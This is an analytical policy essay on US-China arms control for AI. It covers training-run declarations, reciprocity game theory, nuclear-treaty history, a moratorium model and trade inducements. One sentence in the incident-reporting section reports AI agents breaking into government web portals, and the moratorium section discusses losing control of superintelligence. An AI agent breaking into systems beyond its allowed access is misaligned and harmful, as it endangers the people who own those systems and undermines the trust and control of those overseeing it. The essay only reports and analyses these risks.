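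Trump and Xi's agreement in Shenzhen two years later is much less clear. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* gives two versions of it, both from the same interview with Treasury Secretary Bessent. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and in the other, "no major military operation" should begin without a human. A drone's choice of target is a military decision but not a major operation, so the first version would restrict autonomous weapons, while the second would let a commander start an attack and leave machines to choose the targets.

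Chinese accounts do not help to choose between them. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) relays Xi's appeal to keep AI under human control, but that is a proposal, not a record of an agreement. China's official summary mentions a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. In Geneva that week, American officials said only that the two leaders had discussed human control of autonomous weapons. Until Beijing confirms more than that, the Shenzhen understanding is best treated as one side's report of a conversation.

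The limits also remain undefined. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations.

The Geneva talks concerned autonomous weapons, which Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) defines as systems that select and attack targets based on sensor data rather than human input. Governments have discussed them for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its members decide by consensus. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026, and in October 163 states backed a General Assembly committee's call to negotiate an instrument.

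The treaty's review conference in November fell short of that. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and later refused to accept the word "negotiate". On 21 November, the conference agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". A group of government experts has two years to do so and will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

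Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on one in the Guardian, lists China among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one. The United States hesitated to accept a binding treaty, although diplomats said its delegates looked for a compromise while Russia obstructed. China risked little by being open to a protocol, since Russia's opposition meant that nobody would soon ask China to act on that position.

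The larger obstacle is that armies already use the technology. According to the same report, Israel and the United States have used AI-based targeting systems for tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. In September, Defense Secretary Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026). Vaynman and Volpe place drones since 2006 in the dead zone because armies and hobbyists fly similar machines. A switch between human and automatic targeting is even harder to see.

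A more modest rule is that states notify each other of incidents, which is the purpose of the channel announced in September. Rivals share the danger that an accident will be mistaken for an attack. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government portal and several American government sites, and officials in Beijing might misread a similar accident at a Chinese ministry. But if a government kept quiet about an accident inside its own laboratories, its rivals would have no way to notice.

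A cap on frontier training would do the most to prevent loss of control, but it is the hardest rule to agree on. A cap above what American companies have already reached would let China climb towards it while the United States stood still, and a lower cap would require China to accept second place. Vaynman and Volpe noted in 2023 that China seemed unwilling to consider arms control until it caught up, and the American lead in chips remains very large.

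### An agreement to declare training runs

An agreement to declare large training runs in advance would require more sacrifice from states than the affirmations, which require none, but less than the cap, which requires too much. No such agreement exists, so the example from here on is hypothetical.

Suppose the United States and China each promise to give the other 30 days' notice of every training run that will use more than 10²⁶ operations. The promise covers companies and government agencies, military and civilian work, and runs that a state's own companies carry out in data centres abroad. Each declaration lists the developer, site, starting date and planned compute, but not the model's purpose, code, data or parameters. Neither state accepts any limit on what it may train.

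The threshold of 10²⁶ operations is the one in President Biden's 2023 order on AI. An Nvidia H100 chip performs something like 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training, so a run of that size would occupy about 29,000 of them for 100 days. The Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, with capacity equal to about 81,000 H100s, could finish it in five weeks if it did nothing else. Work on that scale is hard to hide completely, but governments are still developing the technical means to check what the chips are calculating.

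Lowering the threshold would make the exchange of information more equal but breaches harder to detect, and negotiators would have to choose which matters more. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 was trained with five times as much computation as the threshold, and DeepSeek-R1 with a twenty-fifth as much. Newer Chinese models have probably used more than R1, but American companies would still have more to declare at first, so Beijing would learn more than it disclosed. A threshold of 10²⁴ operations would bring in more Chinese runs, but it would also cover runs that need only about 300 chips for 100 days, which a state could hide in an ordinary office building.

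A state that declared a training run would reveal to its rival that a stronger model was coming, often months before its release. Military planners would object more strongly, because the agreement would cover military runs too. In return, each government could check what it sees against what the other has declared, and would have less reason to assume the worst about every new data centre.

### Whether to begin with easy rules

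Fujimoto and Benz favour a gradual approach and recommend confidence-building measures like those of the Cold War. Governments are still working out what they want from AI, so it may be too early for limits. Easy rules may build habits of cooperation, as officials agree on definitions and learn before a crisis whether the other side answers messages.

Long-range missiles are the best historical case for this view. The SALT agreements of the 1970s relied on each side's own intelligence to check compliance, and later treaties on nuclear missiles added inspections of specific military sites. The two sides' commitments grew more demanding over about two decades.

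The history of anti-satellite weapons suggests that an easy agreement does not always lead to a harder one. Both superpowers signed the 1967 space treaty readily and kept it, but it did not help them agree on anti-satellite weapons once satellites had become useful and their purpose ambiguous. On Vaynman and Volpe's account, rockets had become easy to identify and satellites had not, so the technology mattered more than the habit of agreement. This is discouraging for AI, which is still spreading, and is a reason to agree on difficult rules early.

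Agreeing on easy rules can also use up political effort. Leaders have little time together, and a summit that produces an affirmation of human control may leave them feeling that they have dealt with the subject. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, complained to reporters after the Geneva conference that states had settled for talking "for the 14th year", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The American delegates' remark about Shenzhen is a small example of the risk, because they cited a conversation between leaders while their government held back from a treaty. The government was reluctant before the conversation, and there is no evidence that the conversation caused this, but the delegates could still cite it.

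During the years in Geneva, the expert group did at least produce a text of "elements for an instrument", so a future negotiation would have a starting point.

An easy rule is better judged by whether keeping it forces a government to build something that a harder rule would also need. The US-Chinese affirmation of human control over nuclear weapons fails this test, because neither government had to change anything to comply. A channel for reporting AI incidents passes if it leads each side to require reports from its own companies. A rule that states must declare training runs would demand more. The United States would have to legally require developers to report their plans before training begins, while the June 2026 order asks only for voluntary access before release. China would have to extend its registration rules from public services to the training behind them, and its army would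 have to take part. If Congress refused to impose the reporting duty, both governments would find out while working on a rule that restricts nobody's research, rather than in the middle of negotiating a cap.

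## Making one state's restraint depend on the other's

No authority can force the United States and China to keep a rule, so each has to rely on what the other would lose by breaking it. Under reciprocity, each state restrains itself only as long as the other does. This requires no goodwill, since a state that values its rival's restraint has a selfish reason to maintain its own.

Robert Keohane's article *Reciprocity in International Relations* (*International Organization*, 1986) distinguishes two kinds of reciprocity. Specific reciprocity is an exchange of equal value between particular partners, such as one inspection for another. Diffuse reciprocity is looser and often takes place within a group, whose members contribute out of a sense of obligation without keeping exact accounts. Keohane adds in a note that diffuse cooperation depends on the group continuing to function, not on how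 any particular member behaves. Governments combine the two under world trade rules when they bargain over tariffs item by item and then extend each cut to every member.

Rivals that distrust each other feel little mutual obligation, so they usually have to start with specific reciprocity, in which each side exchanges a concession for an equal one. They must then agree on what counts as equal, which is hard when one has about seven times as much compute as the other.

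### When keeping a promise pays

Game theorists study specific reciprocity with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Here, cooperating means keeping the rule and defecting means cheating. There are four possible payoffs:

- **T** (temptation) goes to a player that cheats while the other keeps the rule.
- **R** (reward) goes to each player if both keep it.
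- **P** (punishment) goes to each player if both cheat.
- **S** (sucker's payoff) goes to a player that keeps the rule while the other cheats.

Each player's payoff is highest for cheating while the other cooperates (T), followed by mutual cooperation (R), mutual cheating (P) and cooperating while the other cheats (S). If the players meet only once, each does better by cheating whatever the other does. Both therefore cheat and receive P, although both would prefer R.

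States deal with each other repeatedly, which changes the calculation. Suppose each government follows the rule until it discovers that the other has cheated, then cheats permanently. Discovery takes n periods. A government gives a payoff one period from now a weight of δ (delta), between 0 and 1, relative to the same payoff today. Impatience and any chance that the relationship will end both lower δ.

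A government that keeps the rule receives R in every period, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A government that cheats receives T for n periods and P from then on, worth [T(1 − δⁿ) + Pδⁿ]/(1 − δ). Keeping the rule is at least as good when

R ≥ T(1 − δⁿ) + Pδⁿ,

which rearranges to

δⁿ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

T − R is what a state gains by cheating in each period before discovery. T − P is that gain plus what the state loses in each period afterwards. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derived the same condition for continuous time, with the detection delay in place of n.

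The online chapter *Repeated Games* uses the common textbook values T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, which make the right-hand side 2/4, or 0.5. If the victim discovers the cheating after one period, δ must be at least 0.5. If discovery takes four periods, δ must be at least the fourth root of 0.5, about 0.84. In both cases, the government must give payoffs at the time of discovery at least half the weight it gives payoffs today.

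The hypothetical agreement to declare training runs above 10²⁶ operations has a period of one month. If a government hides a 100-day run and its rival finds out after four months, the run is already over. The temptation to hide it is modest, because the government gains only secrecy. A cap on training would be much more tempting to break, so the last column of the table raises T to 20. Nobody has measured these payoffs, and the numbers only illustrate how the condition works.

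| Months until discovery | Monthly δ needed to keep a declaration rule (T = 5) | Monthly δ needed to keep a cap (T = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

A monthly δ of 0.84 is easy to meet, since even a government that gave a payoff a year away only an eighth of its present weight would have one that high. But if both governments see a one-in-five chance each year that the agreement will end for some unrelated reason, such as an election or a crisis over Taiwan, their monthly δ can be no higher than about 0.98. That is enough for the declaration rule even if discovery takes a year, but enough for the cap only if discovery is much faster.

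### Where the arithmetic breaks down

An agreement lasts only if each government, given its own payoffs, does better by keeping it than by cheating. Fearon shows that lopsided deals are harder to keep because the state with the worse terms is more tempted to cheat, and that a state that loses little from having no agreement will keep only deals that favour it. American companies would have more runs to declare, and the United States could more easily do without an agreement. On this analysis, Washington would be harder than Beijing to hold to the declaration rule. Beijing would be harder to hold to a cap that fixed the American lead.

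Patience can also delay agreement. The longer two states expect an agreement to last, the more each gains from favourable terms, and the longer each has reason to hold out for them. In Fearon's model, the expected delay grows without limit as the discount factor δ approaches 1. Two governments that expected a declaration rule to last for decades might therefore argue for years about whether to set the threshold at 10²⁶ or 10²⁴. If they expected nobody to keep the rule, they could accept any terms at once, so quick agreement can be a sign that neither expects compliance.

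A short, renewable agreement would lower the stakes of the bargaining, but the states should not be certain when it will end. Players who know which round is the last will cheat in that round, so they have no reason to cooperate in the one before, and so on back to the first. Keohane's notes cite work by the economists Kreps and Wilson showing that a little uncertainty about the other player is enough to make reciprocity rational again.

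The condition tests whether a government would want to cheat, but it leaves out S, the government's payoff if only its rival cheats. A government that fears a ruinous S may refuse to join even when both sides meet the condition.

The calculation assumes that the victim can eventually push the cheat's payoff down to P, so it fails if cheating can win a permanent lead. If a hidden training run produced a system that let its owner dominate the rival from then on, the cheat would keep receiving T and would not be deterred at any value of δ. Faster AI development would also give the victim less time to respond.

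False alarms can also end an agreement. Suppose neither government ever cheats, but each month there is a 2% chance that one of them wrongly concludes the other has, perhaps after spotting a new data centre that turns out to serve video. If a single accusation ends the agreement, it has a slightly less than even chance of surviving three years. The agreement would survive mistakes better with milder punishments, such as cheating for a few periods and then returning to the rule, but these deter less and so require a higher δ.

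Governments are also made up of people whose interests differ, so they don't always act as a single player would. In a review in *International Organization*, Joanne Gowa applied this point to *The Evolution of Cooperation*, the 1984 book in which Robert Axelrod popularised the repeated game. She argued that his model gives too little weight to what happens inside states, and that its advice would therefore be less useful to them than it appears. An American president near the end of a term, for instance, may care little about a punishment that would fall on a successor.

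### Taking the first step

The repeated game explains how restraint can last, but not how it begins between governments that expect the worst of each other. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, writes that leaders hesitate to propose talks partly because looking eager invites the rival to demand more. The great powers have also had no recent scare like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to show them what could happen without an agreement.

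The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to start, called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction (GRIT). As Bunn's *Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers* (2023) explains, one side announces a more peaceful policy and takes a step on its own, large enough for the rival to notice but too small to endanger its own security. It invites a response without specifying one, because a suspicious rival will think any particular demand excessive. If the rival responds, the next step is somewhat larger. If the rival does not, the first side still takes further small steps to make its change of policy unmistakable, and it responds to hostile moves in a measured way. Bunn's earlier article for the Belfer Center, *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), adds that each step should be reversible.

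President Kennedy's papers include a copy of Osgood's book, according to the nonproliferation specialist Sarah Bidgood. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban crisis, Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The Soviet Union paused its own tests without announcing it, stopped jamming the Voice of America and printed the speech in its main newspapers. Within ten days the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, and within about six weeks they completed the Limited Test Ban Treaty. In the following months both announced cuts in military spending and bomb material production, and modest troop withdrawals from the front lines in central Europe. They consulted informally on these measures but did not verify them.

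The treaty is still in force, but it did not cover underground tests, which both states continued into the 1990s. The spending cuts did not last. It is also uncertain how much Kennedy's announcement achieved by itself, because his advisers had sounded out Moscow beforehand and both leaders had just been through the Cuban missile crisis. Bunn was writing to persuade later presidents to copy Kennedy, so he had reason to stress the successes.

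In 1991, as the Soviet Union was falling apart, President George H. W. Bush withdrew American short-range nuclear weapons from around the world, except for a small force in Europe, and destroyed most of them. He also removed nuclear weapons from surface ships and took bombers off alert. The Soviet Union, and then Russia, responded with similar reductions. Bunn calls these Presidential Nuclear Initiatives the fastest nuclear reductions ever made. They included no inspections, so when American officials later accused Russia of failing to complete its share, they had no agreed means of proving it.

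Other first steps have had no such response. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev halted nuclear tests in August 1985, but the Reagan administration went on testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. The Biden administration promised not to destroy satellites in missile tests, and scores of countries did the same, but Russia and China had not done so when Bunn was writing. The administration also published commitments on military AI, including human control of nuclear launch decisions. China affirmed that principle with the United States in 2024, more than a year later, but there is no evidence that the earlier US commitment led it to do so.

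A rival's response to small steps may be a poor guide to its response to larger ones. Bidgood cites an objection by the scholar Nicholas Wheeler that nothing in GRIT ensures a rival will stay trustworthy as the stakes rise, when it has more to gain by taking advantage. Osgood's later version of GRIT, from 1980, put much more emphasis on protecting the initiator if the other side defects.

GRIT could be adapted to AI without much sacrifice. Washington could persuade its companies to let it announce, for six months, every training run above 10²⁶ operations, and could invite Beijing to respond as it chose. Beijing could also go first, by reporting serious accidents at its own laboratories or declaring the training runs of its state institutes. The response need not be of the same kind, which Bidgood counts as an advantage of unilateral steps between unequal powers. Announcements would not slow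 any training run, and a government could easily stop making them after six months if the other did not respond.

### From the INF Treaty to the end of New START

In November 1981 President Reagan proposed that both superpowers give up their intermediate-range missiles in Europe. According to Perkovich's *No Losers*, he did so partly because hawkish administrations sometimes have to appear interested in arms control to win money from Congress for new weapons. To Washington's surprise, Gorbachev accepted six years later. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. To reach the same limit, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, each in front of the other's inspectors.

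Equal limits can still favour one side. *The Purposes of Arms Control* observes that states often use negotiations to gain advantage, for example by proposing equal limits on a weapon that matters more to their rival. The INF Treaty did not cover missiles on ships and aircraft, in which the United States was strong.

The START treaty of 1991 capped American and Soviet long-range weapons, and New START lowered the limits in 2010 to 1,550 deployed warheads for each side. Data exchanges and inspections let each side check the other's numbers. By Perkovich's figures, total stocks fell from peaks of about 31,000 American and 40,000 Soviet warheads to roughly 4,000 each.

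Russia later deployed a missile that the INF Treaty banned, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in New START's inspections and data exchanges. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* (2026) records that President Putin offered to respect its main limits for another year. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* recommended accepting the offer with some verification. Trump declined it and said he would seek a wider format that included China.

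China had stayed outside these treaties on the grounds that its arsenal was much smaller, and the arsenal's rapid expansion has made a two-sided bargain less attractive to Washington. According to Perkovich, American planners want enough weapons to deter Russia and China at the same time, but each of them sees a force of that size as aimed at itself. AI so far has only two leading states, so a bargain between them is easier to balance than one among three.

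### Answering a breach

A government that suspects a breach can ask for an explanation, suspend an equivalent obligation, withdraw in stages or leave.

Asking about a suspected violation is easy and allows for honest mistakes. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not permit one. Soviet officials said it was for tracking spacecraft. The United States kept pressing and stayed in the treaty, and in 1989 Moscow admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. The United States could safely wait six years because one unfinished radar could not change the nuclear balance. But when it asked about the missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, Russia only issued denials and went on deploying it. An AI training run takes a few months, so questions about one would need answers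 within days.

Suspending the same obligation that the other state has suspended is proportionate and easy to reverse. After Russia suspended inspections under New START, the United States stopped sending it most of the treaty's notifications, and both said they would stay within the limits. But each then knew less about the other's forces, at a time when relations were at their worst. In a declaration agreement, if one state stops declaring and the other does the same, both lose the information they joined to get. It would be better to withhold something else that the other side values, such as a concession on trade or chips.

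Iran tried graduated withdrawal after Trump took the United States out of the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme in 2018, while Iran was complying. Iran waited a year, then exceeded the agreement's limits in stages and said it would return if it received the promised economic relief. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which it could quickly have enriched to weapons grade, according to the Arms Control Association. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites that month and attacked the country again in February 2026. Iran meant each stage as pressure, but its opponents saw progress towards a bomb, and returning to the limits would not have erased what its engineers had learned.

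When a state leaves a treaty because the other side has violated it, the violator is also freed from the treaty's limits. Once the United States had quit the INF Treaty, Russia could deploy its missile openly. Withdrawal from one agreement can also lead the other side to abandon another. Russia had been complying with the ABM Treaty when President George W. Bush withdrew from it in 2002 to build missile defences against states such as North Korea and Iran. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, an agreement to remove multiple warheads from land-based missiles.

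Perkovich writes that Russia has tended to cheat on agreements and the United States to withdraw from them. He suggests that cheating is less risky for governments without rival parties or a free press. An American president who wants out of an agreement can leave it openly, and Perkovich writes that many countries now doubt whether the United States is a trustworthy partner. Both habits make it harder to design a reciprocal rule.

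Open withdrawal is also harder to deter than cheating. Reciprocity relies on the threat that the agreement will end, which does not deter a state that wants it to end. A state that leaves has decided that it would do at least as well without the rule, or in the terms of the game, that its P is no lower than its R. Powerful states are more likely to think so. Perkovich suggests that some violations show that shifts in technology or military strength have made a bargain lopsided, and that adjusting the terms may keep a party that would otherwise cheat or leave. A long notice period also gives the other side time to adjust. The ABM Treaty required six months' notice, which is longer than a large training run takes.

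### A moratorium out of self-interest

Reciprocity is weakest where a secret breakthrough could give one state a permanent win. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that states might still hold back from building artificial superintelligence, for fear that the winner would lose control of it. Superintelligence here means AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant work. Two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which called in October 2025 for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be safe.

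The model is a single-round game between two states, so neither can punish the other later. Each state chooses to race or to pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe for both. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a rival that keeps control is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. In a catastrophe, each state loses C, which can be much greater than 1. The leader's head start and the amount of uncertainty determine each side's chance of winning.

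The table gives results from their formulas when the winner takes everything (W = 1) and uncertainty is low (0.1 on their scale).

| | Both race | In between | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals | C below 1.6 | C from 1.6 to 8.9: each pauses only if it expects the other to | C above 8.9 |
| A leader with an 88% chance of winning on equal terms | C below 1.4 | C from 1.4 to 3.6: the leader pauses and the laggard races | C above 3.6 |

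If total defeat is worth 0 and victory is worth 1, a C of 1.6 means that catastrophe is worth −1.6. Anyone who took a 15% chance of human extinction seriously would put C far above every threshold in the table. A smaller winner's advantage (W) would also make a joint pause easier to sustain. If W were 0.7, equal rivals could sustain one with C at only 0.8.

Opponents of a moratorium reply that a leader gains by racing and would lose its advantage by stopping. Roussel and colleagues cite the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, which warned that a one-sided halt would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed to Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had announced a plan to reach superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment. The model partly supports the opponents' argument. If the leader in the second row pauses and the laggard does not,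 the leader's chance of winning falls from 88% to 62%, but the risk of catastrophe also falls, from 15% to about 6%. The leader pauses only if it thinks catastrophe is bad enough, and the laggard, which has less to lose, needs more persuading.

Several of the model's assumptions make pausing look easier than it would be. One of the two states always builds superintelligence, even if both pause, and a pause makes development perfectly safe and somewhat slower. Under a real moratorium nobody would build the system, and when it ended people might still not know how to make it safe. The model also places all the payoffs at the end, whereas a state that stopped in 2026 would lose income every month, and Trump has already refused rules with large economic costs. The 15% risk is the researchers' own judgement, drawn from surveys of experts who disagree widely. If the risk is 5%, the smallest C at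 which equal rivals can sustain a joint pause rises from 1.6 to 2.9.

The result also depends on what leaders believe about the danger. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are growing more worried, citing evidence such as opinion polls, the Bletchley Declaration and President Biden's 2023 order on AI. Trump has since revoked that order, so official concern can also fall. Xi's July 2026 speech is better evidence for their view.

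Roussel and colleagues present self-interest as necessary but not sufficient for a moratorium, and they name the lack of means to verify AI agreements as another obstacle. They also expect that in a game with several rounds, a pause would stay rational only until further safety work was worth less than getting ahead of the rival. Two states could therefore both want the pause at the start and still have reason to fear how it would end.

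## Offering benefits for joining and costs for staying out

Under reciprocity, a state that restrains itself gets only the other side's restraint in return. If that is not enough to persuade it, other governments can also offer money, technology or market access, or withhold these from states that stay out. The best-known success of this approach is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that phased out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer.

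### How the Montreal Protocol won its members

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap gases that manufacturers put in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam, were the main cause of damage to the layer of ozone in the upper atmosphere that shields life from ultraviolet light. Chemists warned of this damage in 1974, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone over Antarctica. In 1987, 24 states and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol and promised to halve their use of five CFCs within about a decade.

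Many states had reason to stay outside the Montreal Protocol. The ozone layer would recover for members and non-members alike, and a non-member could keep using cheap CFCs and perhaps attract factories that members no longer wanted. China and India mattered most, since hundreds of millions of their people did not yet own a refrigerator.

The negotiators began with trade restrictions. Members stopped importing the chemicals from non-members in 1990, and refrigerators, air conditioners and other products containing them in 1993. The negotiators also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards, but dropped the idea because customs officers could not have identified these goods. Non-members that showed they met the treaty's limits were exempt, so the restrictions penalised CFC use rather than refusal to sign.

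Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person each year could also wait ten years before making the cuts.

China and India still had not joined, because they wanted help with the cost of switching. In London in 1990, members agreed to phase out CFCs completely and to create a fund, financed by industrial countries, to pay the extra cost of using substitutes in developing countries. The first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since received more than $4 billion, and rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs it.

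The economist Scott Barrett has explained why trade limits become more powerful as membership grows. A simplified version of the argument starts from the fact that a state gets nearly the same ozone layer whether it joins or not, so that benefit drops out of its decision. Let c be the cost of keeping the rule, a the aid a member receives, t the trade a non-member loses with each member, and k the number of members. Joining pays when

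t × k > c − a.

Suppose that joining costs a state 10 (c) and that each existing member adds 0.2 (t) to the gain from joining. Without aid, joining is worthwhile only when there are more than 50 members, so a treaty with 40 would stall. If aid covers 4 of the 10, the threshold falls to 30, and a treaty with 40 members would attract every similar state still outside. Delaying the cost has much the same effect as aid, because governments care less about a cost ten years away.

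A trade ban also hurts the states that impose it, so outsiders may doubt that members will impose one. Barrett argues that the threat was credible in this case because members who kept trading would have lost manufacturers to countries outside the treaty. The treaty also took effect only once it had at least 11 members accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, so the first to join did not have to bear the costs alone.

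The leading states would probably have cut their use of CFCs even without the inducements. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the benefits to the United States of cutting CFCs would be about 65 times the cost, even if no other country did the same, and DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them. The aid and the trade limits matter most in explaining why states with less reason to act also joined, and by 2009 every UN member had done so.

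Joining did not end all cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace about half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell again.

### What the European Union could offer

The European Union (EU) went much further by requiring applicant states to change their laws and institutions before joining. It took in 12 new members in 2004 and 2007, ten of them formerly communist. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2017), in *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe*, review how well their "external incentives model" explains the results. In the model, a government complies if the reward is worth more to it than what it would give up to meet the conditions. If it refuses, the EU usually just withholds the reward.

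Four things make offering benefits more likely to work. The reward should be large, prompt and material, not just praise. The conditions should be clear, with regular feedback, or governments will procrastinate or take the wrong measures. Both the promise to give the reward and the threat to withhold it must be credible. The domestic consequences of complying must also be bearable, which depends on whether the government might lose power, whether powerful groups can block the change, and whether officials have the means to carry it out.

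Credibility is the hardest to arrange, because making the threat of exclusion more believable makes the promise of admission less so. The less the EU needs an applicant, the easier it is to believe that the EU will reject it, and the harder it is to believe that the EU will eventually admit it. As the EU invests in preparing applicants, they become more confident of admission but have less reason to fear exclusion.

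The record broadly supports the model. Before the EU offered membership to the Eastern European states, its influence on their laws was patchy, and afterwards the offer became the main cause of change. In the Western Balkans and Turkey, the offer became less credible as existing members tired of enlargement, and the EU's influence weakened. Most of the new members broke the rules of the single market less often than most of the old ones, although the model predicted that compliance would get worse after accession, when the EU could no longer threaten exclusion. Poland was the main exception. The European Commission can take a government to court for breaking single-market rules, and the court can impose fines. The EU can suspend a member's rights for breaching democratic standards only if all the other governments first agree that a serious breach has occurred, and Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier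 conclude that this threat has had little credibility.

### When the state to be won over is a great power

Neither the United States nor China can join the other the way Estonia joined the EU. The table compares their position with that of the Eastern European applicants.

| Condition | Eastern European applicants | The United States and China, on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Large reward | Membership, with money and votes | Chips, minerals or lower tariffs |
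| Clear conditions | Detailed EU law and regular reports | No agreed text on any limit |
| Credible threat | The EU could manage without any one applicant | Each can retaliate |
| Credible promise | Grew as accession approached | Agreements last months, and presidents reverse them |
| Bearable domestic cost | Usually, with a popular goal to justify it | Falls on leading companies and on the armed forces |

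EU applicants accepted rules that others had written because they needed the EU much more than it needed them. Neither the United States nor China is in that position, and each would expect to help write any rule it was going to follow. China can also build substitutes for much of what the United States withholds, whereas no applicant could build a substitute for EU membership.

The two governments have already shown how unclear conditions can be. After the May 2026 summit in Beijing, the White House said China had agreed to address American concerns about shortages of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. S&P Global's *US says China agreed to address rare earth supply concerns* (2026) notes that Beijing's own statements did not mention the deal. If the United States had promised something in return, the two sides could not have agreed on whether it was due.

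Smaller, divisible rewards are still possible, and they have one advantage over EU membership, which a state receives all at once when it joins. A supplier can deliver chips or minerals in instalments and stop if the state breaks the rule, although it cannot take back what it has already delivered.

### Chips, minerals and tariffs at the end of 2026

American chip controls began in 2022, and China's controls on minerals are partly a response. The table shows the situation in early December 2026.

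| Measure | Current state |
|---|---|
| US controls on AI chips | Newest chips barred; case-by-case licences for Nvidia's older H200 and similar chips since January |
| US controls on renting chips abroad | Since 19 November, licence needed for data centres that give Chinese companies large amounts of compute |
| Controls on chip-making machines | Dutch ban on the most advanced machines since 2019 and on the next tier since 2023; wider US bill before Congress |
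| Chinese ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the US | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Chinese rare earth controls of October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Tariffs | Truce until 10 January 2027; $30 billion reciprocal cut agreed in September; new 20% US tariff on China planned |

Trump decided in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H200 in China. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), shipments could not exceed half the number sold to American customers, a third party had to test the chips in the United States, and the US government collected a 25% tariff. None of these conditions required China to restrain its AI development.

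The new rule on renting closes a gap in the older ones, which covered shipments of chips to China but not Chinese companies' use of chips elsewhere. The think tank IFP estimates that such remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 (Singh, 2026, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). The limit is the computing power of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. In 100 days, that many chips would perform roughly 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, about a fortieth of the threshold in the hypothetical declaration agreement. The data centres must also find out who ultimately owns their customers, and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says exporters should treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign.

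China has used minerals in much the same way. In December 2024 it banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, which was widely seen as retaliation for new American chip controls, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). It suspended the ban for a year in November 2025 but has now extended the suspension by only two months, to January 2027. Licensing requirements and a separate ban on sales to American military users remain. Zhou Mi, a researcher at an institute under China's Commerce Ministry, described the latest extension as "continued goodwill and flexibility" in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). With so short an extension, an American company cannot count on Chinese gallium for a product it will sell in 2028.

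The September 2026 summit produced the tariff cuts, a trade council and the AI dialogue. Mint lists the AI dialogue as part of an eight-point consensus and the trade measures as further results, and does not suggest that either side gave one in exchange for another. On 25 November Washington announced the planned 20% tariff, and Beijing replied that it reserved the right to respond.

### Can chip controls buy restraint?

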